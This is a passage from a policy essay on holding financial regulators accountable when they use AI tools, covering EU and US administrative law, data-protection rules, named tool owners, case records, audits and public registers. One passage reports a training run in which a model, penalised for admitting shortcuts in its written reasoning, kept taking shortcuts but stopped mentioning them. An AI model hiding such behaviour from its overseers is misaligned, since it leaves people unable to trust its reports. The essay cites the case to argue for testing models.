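EU institutions must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The Court of Justice applied this obligation in 1991 in a dispute over customs duty on an electron microscope imported by Munich's technical university. The Commission had asked a group of experts whether European firms made an equivalent, and it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. The group lacked members with the right scientific knowledge, so the Court found that the Commission had breached its obligation. A supervisor who always accepts a model's assessment, and has no other source of information about the case, is in much the same position. Under the ruling, institutions can still rely on outside expertise, but an institution that relies on it completely must make sure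 that it is good enough.

### Reasons for the decision

The ECB's supervisory decisions must state the material facts and legal reasons behind them, and the ECB may base a decision only on facts and objections on which the affected party has had a chance to comment. The second rule can help catch errors made by AI. If a model's summary contains a false statement about a candidate, the ECB must show that statement to the candidate, who is best placed to spot the mistake, before relying on it.

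A score is harder to explain. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg about its contribution to the EU's fund for failing banks. The formula compared each bank with the others, so the bank could not check its contribution without seeing its competitors' confidential data. The Court accepted that the authority running the fund could keep those data secret, but it annulled the decision because the authority had explained too little about the method.

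A regulator that scored banks with AI could expect similar treatment. It might keep other banks' data confidential, but it would have to explain how the scoring worked. A formula can be written down, but a regulator using a language model may be unable to say why one bank received its particular score, even though it can describe the instructions, the inputs and the test results.

Generative AI can also produce convincing reasons that played no part in the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) suggests that the technology could be the ultimate source of "rubber-stamp-able" recommendations for overworked officials, and raises the question of whether thinking is a duty they cannot delegate. Courts require reasons partly because writing them forces officials to test their conclusions. If a supervisor chooses the outcome and a model writes the justification, a judge who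 sees only the text may find nothing wrong with it.

US courts set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, applies the test to the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini. One danger is that a court may set aside a rule containing the model's errors, as it could any other faulty rule.

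Ascher's other argument would apply even to a rule without errors. Agencies must consider the relevant factors, respond to public comments and defend any model they rely on, so officials who merely proofread a machine's draft may not have done the agency's job. He describes this argument as reasonable but untested. The best reply is that senior officials have always signed what their staff drafted, and that a court has little reason to care who wrote a sound explanation. The *Morgan* cases support both sides, because the 1936 ruling requires the decision-maker to consider the evidence, while the 1941 ruling makes it hard to prove that a decision-maker failed to do so. The department's general counsel reportedly said that "we want good enough", which would give challengers to its rules unusually helpful evidence.

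An agency must respond to significant public comments, which can number in the thousands, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency does not. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that an agency that uses a model to summarise the comments may be unable to check the summary without reading them all. The essay suggests testing the model on comments from past rules, and not using it if checking proves impracticable.

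Two recent Supreme Court rulings also affect who answers for an agency's reasoning. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the law, so an AI model's interpretation of a statute gains no special weight when an agency adopts it. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from removal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads these rulings as an attempt to give authority to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible. He distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from identifying who is responsible for it. *Slaughter* makes it easier for voters to hold the president responsible, but it does not help a bank find out why an AI tool gave it a poor score.

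### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Laws on data and AI differ most in how they treat tools that only assist an official, and nearly all supervisors use AI this way.

| Law | Does it cover AI that assists an official? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the decision still counts as solely automated | A ban with exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Not if a human is meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
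| Australian privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Yes, if it substantially assists the decision | Disclosure that such a system is in use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, but bank supervision is not on the list | Human oversight, testing and records |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and provide safeguards. The separate regulation that applies to EU institutions, including the ECB, contains nearly the same rule. Only people have these rights, so a candidate for a bank's board can rely on them but a bank with a bad AI score cannot.

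The word "solely" does not necessarily exclude a tool whose output a supervisor reviews. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A candidate could use this ruling against a tool that rated people's suitability if supervisors nearly always followed the rating. The ruling would be much harder to use against Heimdall, which gives no score.

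The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025, dropping the general ban for most data but keeping it for sensitive data such as health records. The new version also introduced the Article 22C safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Huq notes that these safeguards do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. A regulator can therefore avoid them by involving a person, but it must be able to show that the person's involvement is meaningful, which could be difficult if each reviewer has three minutes per file.

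According to *Know your ADM* (Wright, 2026), Australia's new duty covers systems that "substantially assist" a decision with a significant effect on an individual. It therefore covers tools that the British and European rules mostly miss. But a person can learn that a system was used without learning whether it made a mistake in their case.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using it must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to what human review needs to have a chance of working.

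Few financial supervisors will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits, credit scores for individuals, recruitment, policing, migration and the courts. It does not include ranking banks, detecting market abuse or drafting inspection findings. A lawyer might argue that vetting directors counts as selecting people for jobs, although the bank selects them and the ECB only approves its choice. Even a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people. Highlighting passages for a supervisor to read seems to be a preparatory task, yet a missing highlight caused the failure in the vetting example.

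Oxford Law Blogs (2024) raised the question of whether the ECB must apply the AI Act in its supervision. The Act covers EU institutions that use AI, but its main duties have little effect on uses outside the high-risk list. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Official reviewers in the UK have also criticised the law there. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called it "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is examining whether public bodies' automated decisions need new legislation. It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

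### A proposed scheme for the ECB

Azzutti and Magalhães Batista would fill the gap for bank supervision by adapting the AI Act's method to protect the right to good administration, which includes the right to be given reasons. They classify the ECB's tools by the risk each poses to that right, based on the tool's purpose, the kind of data it uses, and how autonomous and opaque it is.

Tools that collect and organise data by fixed, predictable methods would face light requirements. Tools that are somewhat opaque or autonomous, or that make recommendations using personal data, would need impact assessments, transparency and a human in the loop. The ECB could not use systems that supervisors cannot meaningfully control or understand.

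On these criteria Heimdall would probably fall in the middle group, because it processes candidates' personal data and guides what experts read. That is a better result than under the AI Act. Unlike data protection law, the scheme also covers tools that affect only companies. Its weakness is that it relies on a human in the loop, who may miss many of the errors. The scope of its ban is also unclear. Nobody fully understands how a large language model arrives at an output, so a strict reading would rule out most of the ECB's newer tools, while a loose one would allow any tool that a supervisor can switch off.

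### The missing annex in court

The ECB's approval of the candidate whose annex nobody noticed has two likely legal flaws, neither of which depends on whether AI was involved. The two managers probably had no power to grant the approval. The ECB also had the disclosure in its file and failed to examine it, which looks like a breach of its duty of care.

It is hard to find anyone who can bring the case. The bank and the candidate have no reason to, because they got the decision they wanted. Anyone else can challenge it in the EU courts only if it concerns them directly and individually, which a depositor would almost certainly fail to show. The time limit is about two months, and the newspaper published its story after a year. The ECB can reassess a director itself, but it would then be deciding what to do about its own failure to notice the annex.

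The law works much better if the error harms the candidate. Suppose Heimdall translates "the regulator closed the investigation without findings" as "the regulator concluded its investigation with findings", and the ECB proposes to refuse the candidate. Before refusing, the ECB must show the candidate the facts against them. The candidate can then produce the original letter, which would probably correct the mistake. If the ECB refused anyway, the candidate could challenge the false statement before the review panel or a court. These protections don't help a candidate whom the bank withdraws first.

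Courts are even less likely to review a regulator's decision not to examine a firm. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and it refused. The US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because the agency knows best how to use its limited staff. That presumption makes sense when experienced officials have weighed the competing risks. But it would probably also protect a US regulator that let an AI tool choose which 100 firms to examine, even if none of its officials could explain the choice.

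## Safeguards inside the regulator

As the vetting example showed, few outsiders can challenge a mistake that benefits the firm. The regulator's own staff therefore have to find most of these mistakes, and its managers have to ensure in advance that someone will be able to explain them. Managers can name an owner for each AI system, reserve certain decisions for people, and keep records that let others reconstruct a case. Regulators already take similar steps for their human staff, and a few have begun to extend them to AI.

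### Named owners in banks

Since 2016, the UK's senior managers regime has required banks to name the individuals responsible for each part of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, must approve the most senior of them. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains that every bank needs a separate chief executive, finance chief and chair, and that larger banks need more approved managers. One of the other posts, chief operations, covers internal operations and technology.

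Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and objects to statements that "read like generic job descriptions". When the PRA (2016) applied the regime to itself, it explained that the map as a whole should leave no gaps in accountability. The PRA also expects senior managers to be people, not companies. This avoids a weakness in Australia's drafting guidance, under which a regulator could be the nominee for its own computer.

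If a bank breaks a rule, the PRA can discipline a senior manager under the regime's Duty of Responsibility. It has to show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the bank.
2. The bank broke a relevant requirement.
3. The person was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which this happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

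The PRA says it does not intend to judge these steps with hindsight. It may look beyond the written statement to what the manager actually ran. If two people share a post, each is accountable for all of it.

Nobody has clearly measured how well this works. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread view that the regime has made firms safer, but the PRA runs the regime. Many respondents to a 2023 consultation also wanted to streamline it. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out further reforms, partly to reduce the burden on firms.

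### How UK regulators apply the regime to themselves

The Bank of England and the FCA both apply the main principles of the Senior Managers Regime, although the law does not require them to. Both also publish who is responsible for what, the Bank in *Senior Managers Regime* (2025) and the FCA in *Senior Managers Regime* (2024).

| Responsibility | Bank of England, May 2025 | FCA, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
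| Supervisory work | Deputy Governor, Prudential Regulation, for banks and insurers | An executive director for each sector; the Executive Director of Authorisations for approving individuals |
| Technology | Chief Operating Officer | Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer |
| Data | Chief Operating Officer and Deputy Governor, Monetary Policy, jointly | Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer |
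| AI | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Suppose the FCA used a tool like Heimdall to check applications for senior posts, and it missed a disclosed investigation. The head of authorisations could say that another department had built the tool. The head of data and technology could reply that approving people was not their department's job. Both reported to the chief executive, who would have to answer for the tool along with everything else the FCA does. Responsibility may be less divided at the Bank, where one executive director's title covers authorisations, regulatory technology and international supervision. But the published statement describes only that director's work supervising international banks.

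An entry for each AI system would establish who owns it before anything went wrong. The best owner is probably the person whose staff rely on the output. A technology chief can repair a tool, but the head of authorisations can decide how many missed disclosures are tolerable and order staff to read the files in full. A search tool used by ten departments may need an owner for each important use as well as one for the software.

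The entry could fit within the PRA's 300 words. It should state what the tool is for, what staff must not use it for, what error rate the owner has accepted, who may change it and when it must be switched off. It also needs a rule for handovers, because an owner may leave, as most of the people behind the FDA's tools did. The PRA gives banks up to six months to send a revised statement after a significant change, though it expects them to reallocate the responsibilities sooner. Six months would be too long for a tool that its supplier might update several times in that period.

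However, naming a responsible manager does not ensure that the manager faces consequences. The PRA can discipline a bank's senior manager, but the regulators' own managers are not subject to the same statutory duty. The FCA states that a senior manager who delegates work keeps "ultimate and overall responsibility" for it, but the FCA largely enforces this itself. Parliament's Treasury Committee can question the people at the top of both organisations. Bovens would count this as accountability if they could face consequences as a result.

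### Owners without control

The person named as a tool's owner can become a scapegoat. The head of a department that uses a language model did not train it, cannot predict each output and may not know when the supplier has changed it. If the tool fails, the regulator can still publicly blame that person. This would be another case of Elish's moral crumple zone, but with someone more senior taking the blame.

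The regime's test of reasonable steps is a fairly good answer to this. The PRA's examples include monitoring delegated work, making sure there are enough resources, taking expert advice, and "critically interrogating" internal reports. A manager can do all of these without controlling individual outputs, just as a bank's chief risk officer does not control individual trades.

Suppose the owner of a vetting tool finds that it handles annexes badly and asks for two more staff to read them. If the owner has reported the risk clearly and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive should answer for the consequences. The owner should answer for them if they never asked how the tool handled annexes. The test would also make it harder to use the defence Scott Morrison offered over Robodebt, that ministers must be able to rely on advice, because a senior manager in a bank would have to show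 that they had questioned the advice.

This is fair only if the owner has the power to see test results, restrict the tool or switch it off, and take a dispute over resources to the board. They should also be able to refuse the job. Without these powers, naming an owner would only formalise the "liability mismatch" that public servants described in *Fault Lines*.

Taking reasonable steps can also turn into producing paperwork. The PRA lists minutes, emails and organisation charts among the evidence it might seek, so a nervous owner has a reason to produce many of them. Caputo describes US agencies doing something similar, building "review-proof paper trails" because courts mostly check their procedures. A recent revision of an air quality standard changed one number, but took three years and needed a 200-page preamble. To discourage this, a regulator could judge owners partly on results,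 such as the share of planted errors that their reviewers catch.

### Decisions that people should keep

Some decisions should remain with people even if a tool is accurate and has a diligent owner. Regulators could identify them using three tests, which give different results: whether the decision changes someone's legal position, whether it is hard to undo, and whether it involves a choice between competing values.

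| Task | Changes someone's legal position? | Hard to undo? | Involves a choice between values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a bank director | Yes | Often, since the post may be filled before an appeal ends | Yes, in judging "good repute" |
| Requesting information from a firm | Yes, if the firm has to answer | Partly | Rarely |
| Closing a market-abuse alert | Usually not | Yes, if nobody looks again | Sometimes |
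| Choosing how to rank firms for examination | No | No, the regulator can change it next year | Yes |
| Translating a questionnaire | No | No, if staff keep the original | No |

The easiest test to apply is whether a decision has legal effect, and data protection law already uses a similar one. But this test misses decisions to close an alert or not to examine a firm. Testing whether a decision is hard to undo covers closed alerts, because traders' memories fade and evidence disappears. Neither test covers the choice of how to rank firms, which can affect more people than any single refusal.

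The third test comes from Caputo's work on the "scrutable state", a government whose overseers can understand what it does. He would use AI most freely for large numbers of cases with fairly fixed criteria, such as benefit claims. In technical rule-making, AI could organise evidence for experts. Where reasonable people disagree about values, as they do over drug safety and patients' access to new medicines, AI should set out the options and who gains or loses from each, but the choice needs democratic authority, which no technical system can supply.

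Caputo calls the danger "values laundering", in which a contestable choice appears to be a neutral technical result. In an invented example, a regulator has time to examine only one of two firms. Firm A holds £500 million of customers' money and has a 2% chance of failing, while Firm B holds £20 million and has a 20% chance. A tool that ranks firms by chance of failure puts B first, while one that ranks them by expected loss puts A first, at £10 million against £4 million. Both rankings are correct, but the choice between them determines which firm's customers the regulator protects. If an engineer keeps the software's default setting, nobody with authority has made that choice.

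Officials can also deliberately disguise their own value judgments by blaming the system for an outcome they wanted. Caputo would make the agency record how it set the weights and which errors it decided to tolerate. He acknowledges that critics have long made much the same complaint about scientific advisers, so the problem predates AI.

His categories put licensing with the high-volume cases, which could suggest that AI should do most of the vetting of bank directors. But a vetting file contains questions of fact, such as whether the form is complete, as well as questions of judgement, such as whether an old investigation damages a candidate's reputation. It makes more sense to apply the tests to each question in the file than to the whole procedure.

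Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests how people could keep control of a decision while AI does much of the work. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, and it draws on the law limiting what Congress may delegate to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major significance. By analogy, an AI system might research and propose the risk level at which a company has to evaluate its models more thoroughly, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal.

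The same arrangement would suit market-abuse alerts. A named official would approve the criteria for closing them and, with only a few sets of criteria to review each year, would have time to test each set on old cases.

Regulators already restrict what can be delegated to people. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Committee may not delegate rule-making or the PRA's strategy even to the Bank's own staff. A regulator could add a list of matters that no AI system may decide. The list has to be short, because if officials must personally decide everything that meets any of the tests, they will soon have only three minutes for each file again. For supervision, a workable list might cover every decision against an identifiable person or firm, and the criteria software uses to handle the rest.

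### What the record of a case should hold

Mustacchi wants institutions to be able to reconstruct how AI influenced a piece of analysis. For a regulator, that would include the analysis in a supervisory file.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Output | The exact text, score or highlights that the supervisor saw |
| Version | The model, settings and instructions in use that day |
| Sources | The documents the tool read, in their original form |
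| Reviewer | Who checked the output, and what else they opened |
| Challenge | Any doubt that someone raised, and the answer they got |
| Override | What the reviewer changed or rejected, and why |
| Final owner | The official who decided the case, and the owner of the tool |

The regulator should save the answer as well as the question, because running the question again may produce a different answer. Fastabend's language model gave five different answers to one question. The record should also include the tool's version, since a fault in one version can affect many files. If the ECB discovered that one version of Heimdall had mishandled annexes for four months, it would need to find about 560 vetting files, at the 2025 rate. With the version recorded, staff could list them in minutes and reread the originals. For a tool that ranks firms, the record should include the firms it did not flag,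 since the serious mistakes are among them.

Software can log most of this automatically, but people have to write down their doubts and their reasons for overriding the tool. If that took five minutes for each of the ECB's 1,672 vetting procedures in 2025, it would add up to about 139 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. Machado lists "traceability from data to decision" among the controls that compliance staff should put in place at the ECB.

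Caputo proposes a second file on the system itself, called a Model and System Dossier. It would cover the system's role in decisions, its data, its measured performance, attempts to make it fail, plans for monitoring it, and every change since launch. It would also name who owns the system and who can authorise changes, and state what information the supplier refuses to disclose. A tool that sorts the post would need very little of this documentation, while one that recommends refusing benefits would need nearly all of it.

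Staff may leave their doubts out of a case record, even though these are its most useful part, because a written doubt becomes evidence against them if the approval turns out badly. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank reportedly thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a wrong action, and a permanent log might strengthen that feeling. Managers should therefore be suspicious if a thousand files contain no challenges, and should avoid punishing people for doubts that prove unfounded.

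### Whether AI is easier to question than people

A regulator that uses AI and keeps good records may be easier to question than one that relies only on people. Caputo points out that human reasoning is opaque too. Psychologists have found that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgement, and construct reasons afterwards. When an official refuses a claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons were the real ones, and the official may not know either.

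Investigators can test software in ways they cannot test a person. Suppose the ECB makes two copies of each of 200 old questionnaires and adds the same description of a past investigation to both, in the main form of one and in an annex of the other. If Heimdall highlights 190 of the disclosures in the main forms but only 120 of those in the annexes, the ECB has found a fault before it affects a real candidate. A supervisor reading the same 400 files would soon realise it was a test.

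The same method can help with a single disputed case. An investigator can change one sentence in a candidate's file, run the tool 20 times on each version and see whether the output changes. The Irish tribunal could not do this when it examined the rejected funds executive's interview. It had only the inaccurate minutes, and nobody could repeat the interview under the same conditions.

Correcting a shared AI system may also have a wider effect than overturning one official's decision on appeal. The correction affects every later case, while thousands of the official's colleagues may carry on as before. Caputo adds that AI auditors could examine all of an agency's decisions, where people could manage only a sample. He also hopes that research on the internal workings of models will eventually show which factors influenced a system's decision, though he accepts that current techniques reveal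 little about large models.

A regulator that skips these tests and only reads the reasons a model writes down can miss bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

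That was an accident in training, not a failure of a supervisory tool, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out what the model did, and that training can make this worse. Machado insists that the reasoning behind a tool's output "must always be at our fingertips". An explanation written by the model would not meet that standard. Caputo recognises the problem and recommends checking a model's citations against the file and testing its stated reasons on similar cases.

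For accountability, AI's main advantage over human staff is that a regulator can test it repeatedly. Its written explanations deserve no more trust than a person's. The regulator can lose the ability to test a model if the supplier withdraws the old version, so a contract that guarantees access to old versions would do more for accountability than a feature that explains each answer.

### Rewarding regulators that test their tools

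Caputo wants US courts to give agencies a reason to do this testing. Judges have often accepted an agency's technical conclusions because of its expertise. Under his proposal of "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable only if the agency kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm that it met set standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, and courts would be more sceptical of an agency that had not taken these steps.

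A test can go out of date when the model changes. Caputo would require notice and an updated dossier after a "material" change, such as one that altered approval rates, made the model rely on different factors or affected one group more than another. For example, an agency could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past applications. If the old version recommended approving 900 and the new one 840, applicants would face a stricter rule although nobody had rewritten it. In his view, a change that alters the rule in practice should go through the legal process for amending it.

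The proposal is attractive because judges are better at checking whether an agency tested its model than at evaluating the model. But a good audit provides little information about an individual case. Even if a translation tool is right 99% of the time, a candidate whose letter it mistranslated still needs somebody to read the original. Courts would have to apply the presumption only to the tool's general reliability, not to disputed facts. The proposal would also do nothing about lenient errors that nobody takes to court.

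Caputo expects the cost of auditing to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, because agencies can reuse a test across many decisions. If the cost grows just as fast, he concedes, the plan will have failed and the dossier will become one more layer of procedure.

### Approval before use at the FCA and the ECB

According to Resch, the FCA requires an independent evaluation before it deploys any AI tool, as part of an ethics framework, and has also set up a data and AI risk hub. The ECB requires a risk assessment earlier, before anyone can build a prototype in the Virtual Lab, a cloud workspace where supervisors and data scientists develop tools together.

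Stopping a bad idea before anyone has built it wastes less work, and fewer people will have a stake in defending it. But a regulator cannot measure a tool's error rate until the tool exists, so it also needs a check just before deployment. The FCA's evaluation has the further advantage of being independent of the team that wants the tool. Neither Machado nor Resch reports how many proposals these checks have stopped, so it is hard to tell how demanding the checks are.

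Staff can also start using a tool in ways the regulator didn't approve, even if the software stays the same. An assessor might approve Heimdall as an aid for reviewers who read the whole questionnaire. Two years later, with more files and fewer staff, reviewers may read only the highlighted passages, which makes the tool's mistakes matter far more. The owner should therefore have to seek approval again when staff change how they use the tool, and could learn of such changes from the log of which documents reviewers open.

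### The vetting file with the safeguards in place

Suppose the ECB had made the head of its Authorisation Division the owner of Heimdall's use in vetting. Before launch, the owner runs the test with 200 questionnaires and learns that the tool often misses disclosures in annexes. The owner could delay the launch, but approves it on condition that staff read every annex in full. That decision goes into the system's file, with the owner's name and the test results.

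The ECB also lets only a supervisor decide whether a past investigation affects a candidate's reputation, although Heimdall may point to the investigation. For every candidate, a supervisor must record whether the file discloses an investigation and on which page. The supervisor in this case opens the annex, finds the disclosure and asks the bank for the foreign regulator's closing letter.

The record now shows that Heimdall highlighted 14 passages, none of them in the annex, and identifies the version of Heimdall used. It also contains the original questionnaire, the supervisor's name, the request for the letter and a note adding the annex to the relevant passages. The supervisor's assessment determines whether the two managers may approve the candidate or must send the case to the Supervisory Board. If it goes to the Board, the ECB could apply the PRA's principle that senior managers are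 accountable for their own contributions to collective decisions.

The ECB might still approve the candidate, perhaps rightly. But when the newspaper calls a year later, the ECB can say who considered the investigation, what they read and why they thought it did not matter.

The supervisor might instead have skimmed the annex and recorded that it disclosed nothing. The approval would be just as flawed, and the supervisor would deserve some of the blame. But a parliamentary committee could also ask the owner why the launch went ahead with a known weakness, and whether staff had enough time to read the annexes. None of these safeguards would reveal an investigation that the candidate had left out of the questionnaire altogether.

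## Scrutiny from outside the regulator

Depositors, journalists and members of parliament cannot question a regulator about an AI tool they have never heard of. Even the firms that the tool ranks may not know it exists. Some governments now require public bodies to disclose and test their AI systems, and auditors and parliamentary committees have begun to ask about them. Outsiders have learned a fair amount about which tools public bodies use, but much less about how often those tools are wrong.

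### Canada's rules for automated decisions

Canada has had government-wide rules since 2019. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before a system goes into use, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score on this assessment puts the system at one of four levels, which had these requirements in the 2023 version of the directive:

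| Level | Expected impact | Expert reviewers | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | At least one | A person | The head of the department |
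| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department must publish the experts' review or a plain-language summary of it. At the higher levels, it must also explain any refusal or regulatory action to the person or business affected. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, taking the measures required at a level does not lower the system's level, so a department cannot avoid the rules for Level III by adding a human reviewer.

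Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers much of the decision support that European data protection law misses. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if the software only gives an officer a summary or a score and the officer makes the final decision. Businesses count as clients under the directive. The guide's examples of covered decisions include approving a medicine and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. A Canadian department that used a tool like Heimdall to vet people would therefore probably have to assess it. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but the guide does not state whether the country's bank supervisor is one of them.

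The directive does less about firms that a tool does not flag, because in those cases the regulator has made no decision about anyone's rights, and the firms' customers are not the regulator's clients.

Departments also seem to have published few of the assessments. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, which found that only 4% (about 12) had a publicly available assessment. Some of the others may have been too old for the directive or outside its scope, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of the missing assessments. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

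### The US rules on high-impact AI

The White House budget office, known as OMB, issued a memo on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, applied it explicitly to independent regulators, which an earlier executive order on government AI had left out. The strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to credit. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. An agency that uses it must:

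- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews, and which the person accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the system for problems after deployment;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
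- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The signature is valuable because it identifies someone who accepted the tool's known weaknesses. But the words "principal basis" are open to interpretation. A regulator with a tool like Heimdall could say that it based its decision on the questionnaire, not the highlighting. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Bank and market supervision are not on the list, but translation that directly informs an agency's decision is, so a tool that translated candidates' questionnaires might qualify. An official could still rebut the presumption in writing.

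An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI.

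That month, the technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The rules therefore seem to have changed what some agencies did.

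Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which freed those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. An outsider can't easily tell whether these were sensible corrections, because the agency that decides whether a system is high-impact is also the one that would have to do the extra work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises nuclear plants, reported no high-impact uses at all.

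The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had not posted an updated inventory of its AI at the time of FedScoop's report. The Department of Transportation, which planned to draft rules with Gemini, had not posted one either.

Seven months before the deadline, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, was still planning to develop processes for handling waivers and documenting the minimum practices, according to its *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025). Under the plan, each division would have to certify every year that its list of AI uses was complete, but could ask to keep a use off the public list where the law or government policy barred disclosure. Some everyday tools may also be hard to find in any agency's inventory, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*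 (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form.

A firm or person harmed by an agency's failure to follow the memo cannot rely on it in court, because the memo creates no rights for the public. That leaves OMB, which is part of the White House, as the main enforcer. For an independent regulator, OMB's role is closer to control than to accountability in Bovens's sense, since OMB sets conditions in advance and can demand reports. The conditions are reasonable, but a future White House could use the same powers to discourage a tool that caught firms it wanted to protect.

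### Public registers

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. The Netherlands now has a national register, and UK public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025.

Das and colleagues studied all 409 systems in the Canadian register, from 42 institutions. They counted the entries by features such as user, developer and status, and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about the software, the organisation around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher coded the entries first, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how consistently different people would code the same entry. The study can show what the entries contain, but not how well the systems work.

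About 86% of the systems were for government employees, not the public. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Roughly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many described tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any risk or limitation. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret the output or recognise a failure.

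The entry most relevant to supervision describes Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet the register contains almost nothing about how officers review its matches. A reader can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or must carry out a search, although this largely determines who is responsible for what happens to the traveller.

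Some systems may be missing altogether. Chinook, a tool the immigration department used in processing visa applications, had already attracted wide criticism, but it does not appear under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, anyone who had read about Chinook in the news and looked it up would have found nothing.

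The government describes the register as an early version for gathering feedback. It compiled the entries partly from published impact assessments, responses to access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. So people who had asked about particular systems helped to build the list, and they may have found information that a department would not have volunteered.

The register fields that Das and colleagues list include the developer, the supplier and the expected results, but no responsible official, error rate or route for complaints. Adding these would make the register more useful for holding a department to account. A regulator's entry could give the job title of the tool's owner, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught in the latest test, and the date of that test. A journalist or a committee could then ask about an old date or a blank field.

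### Auditors and parliamentary committees

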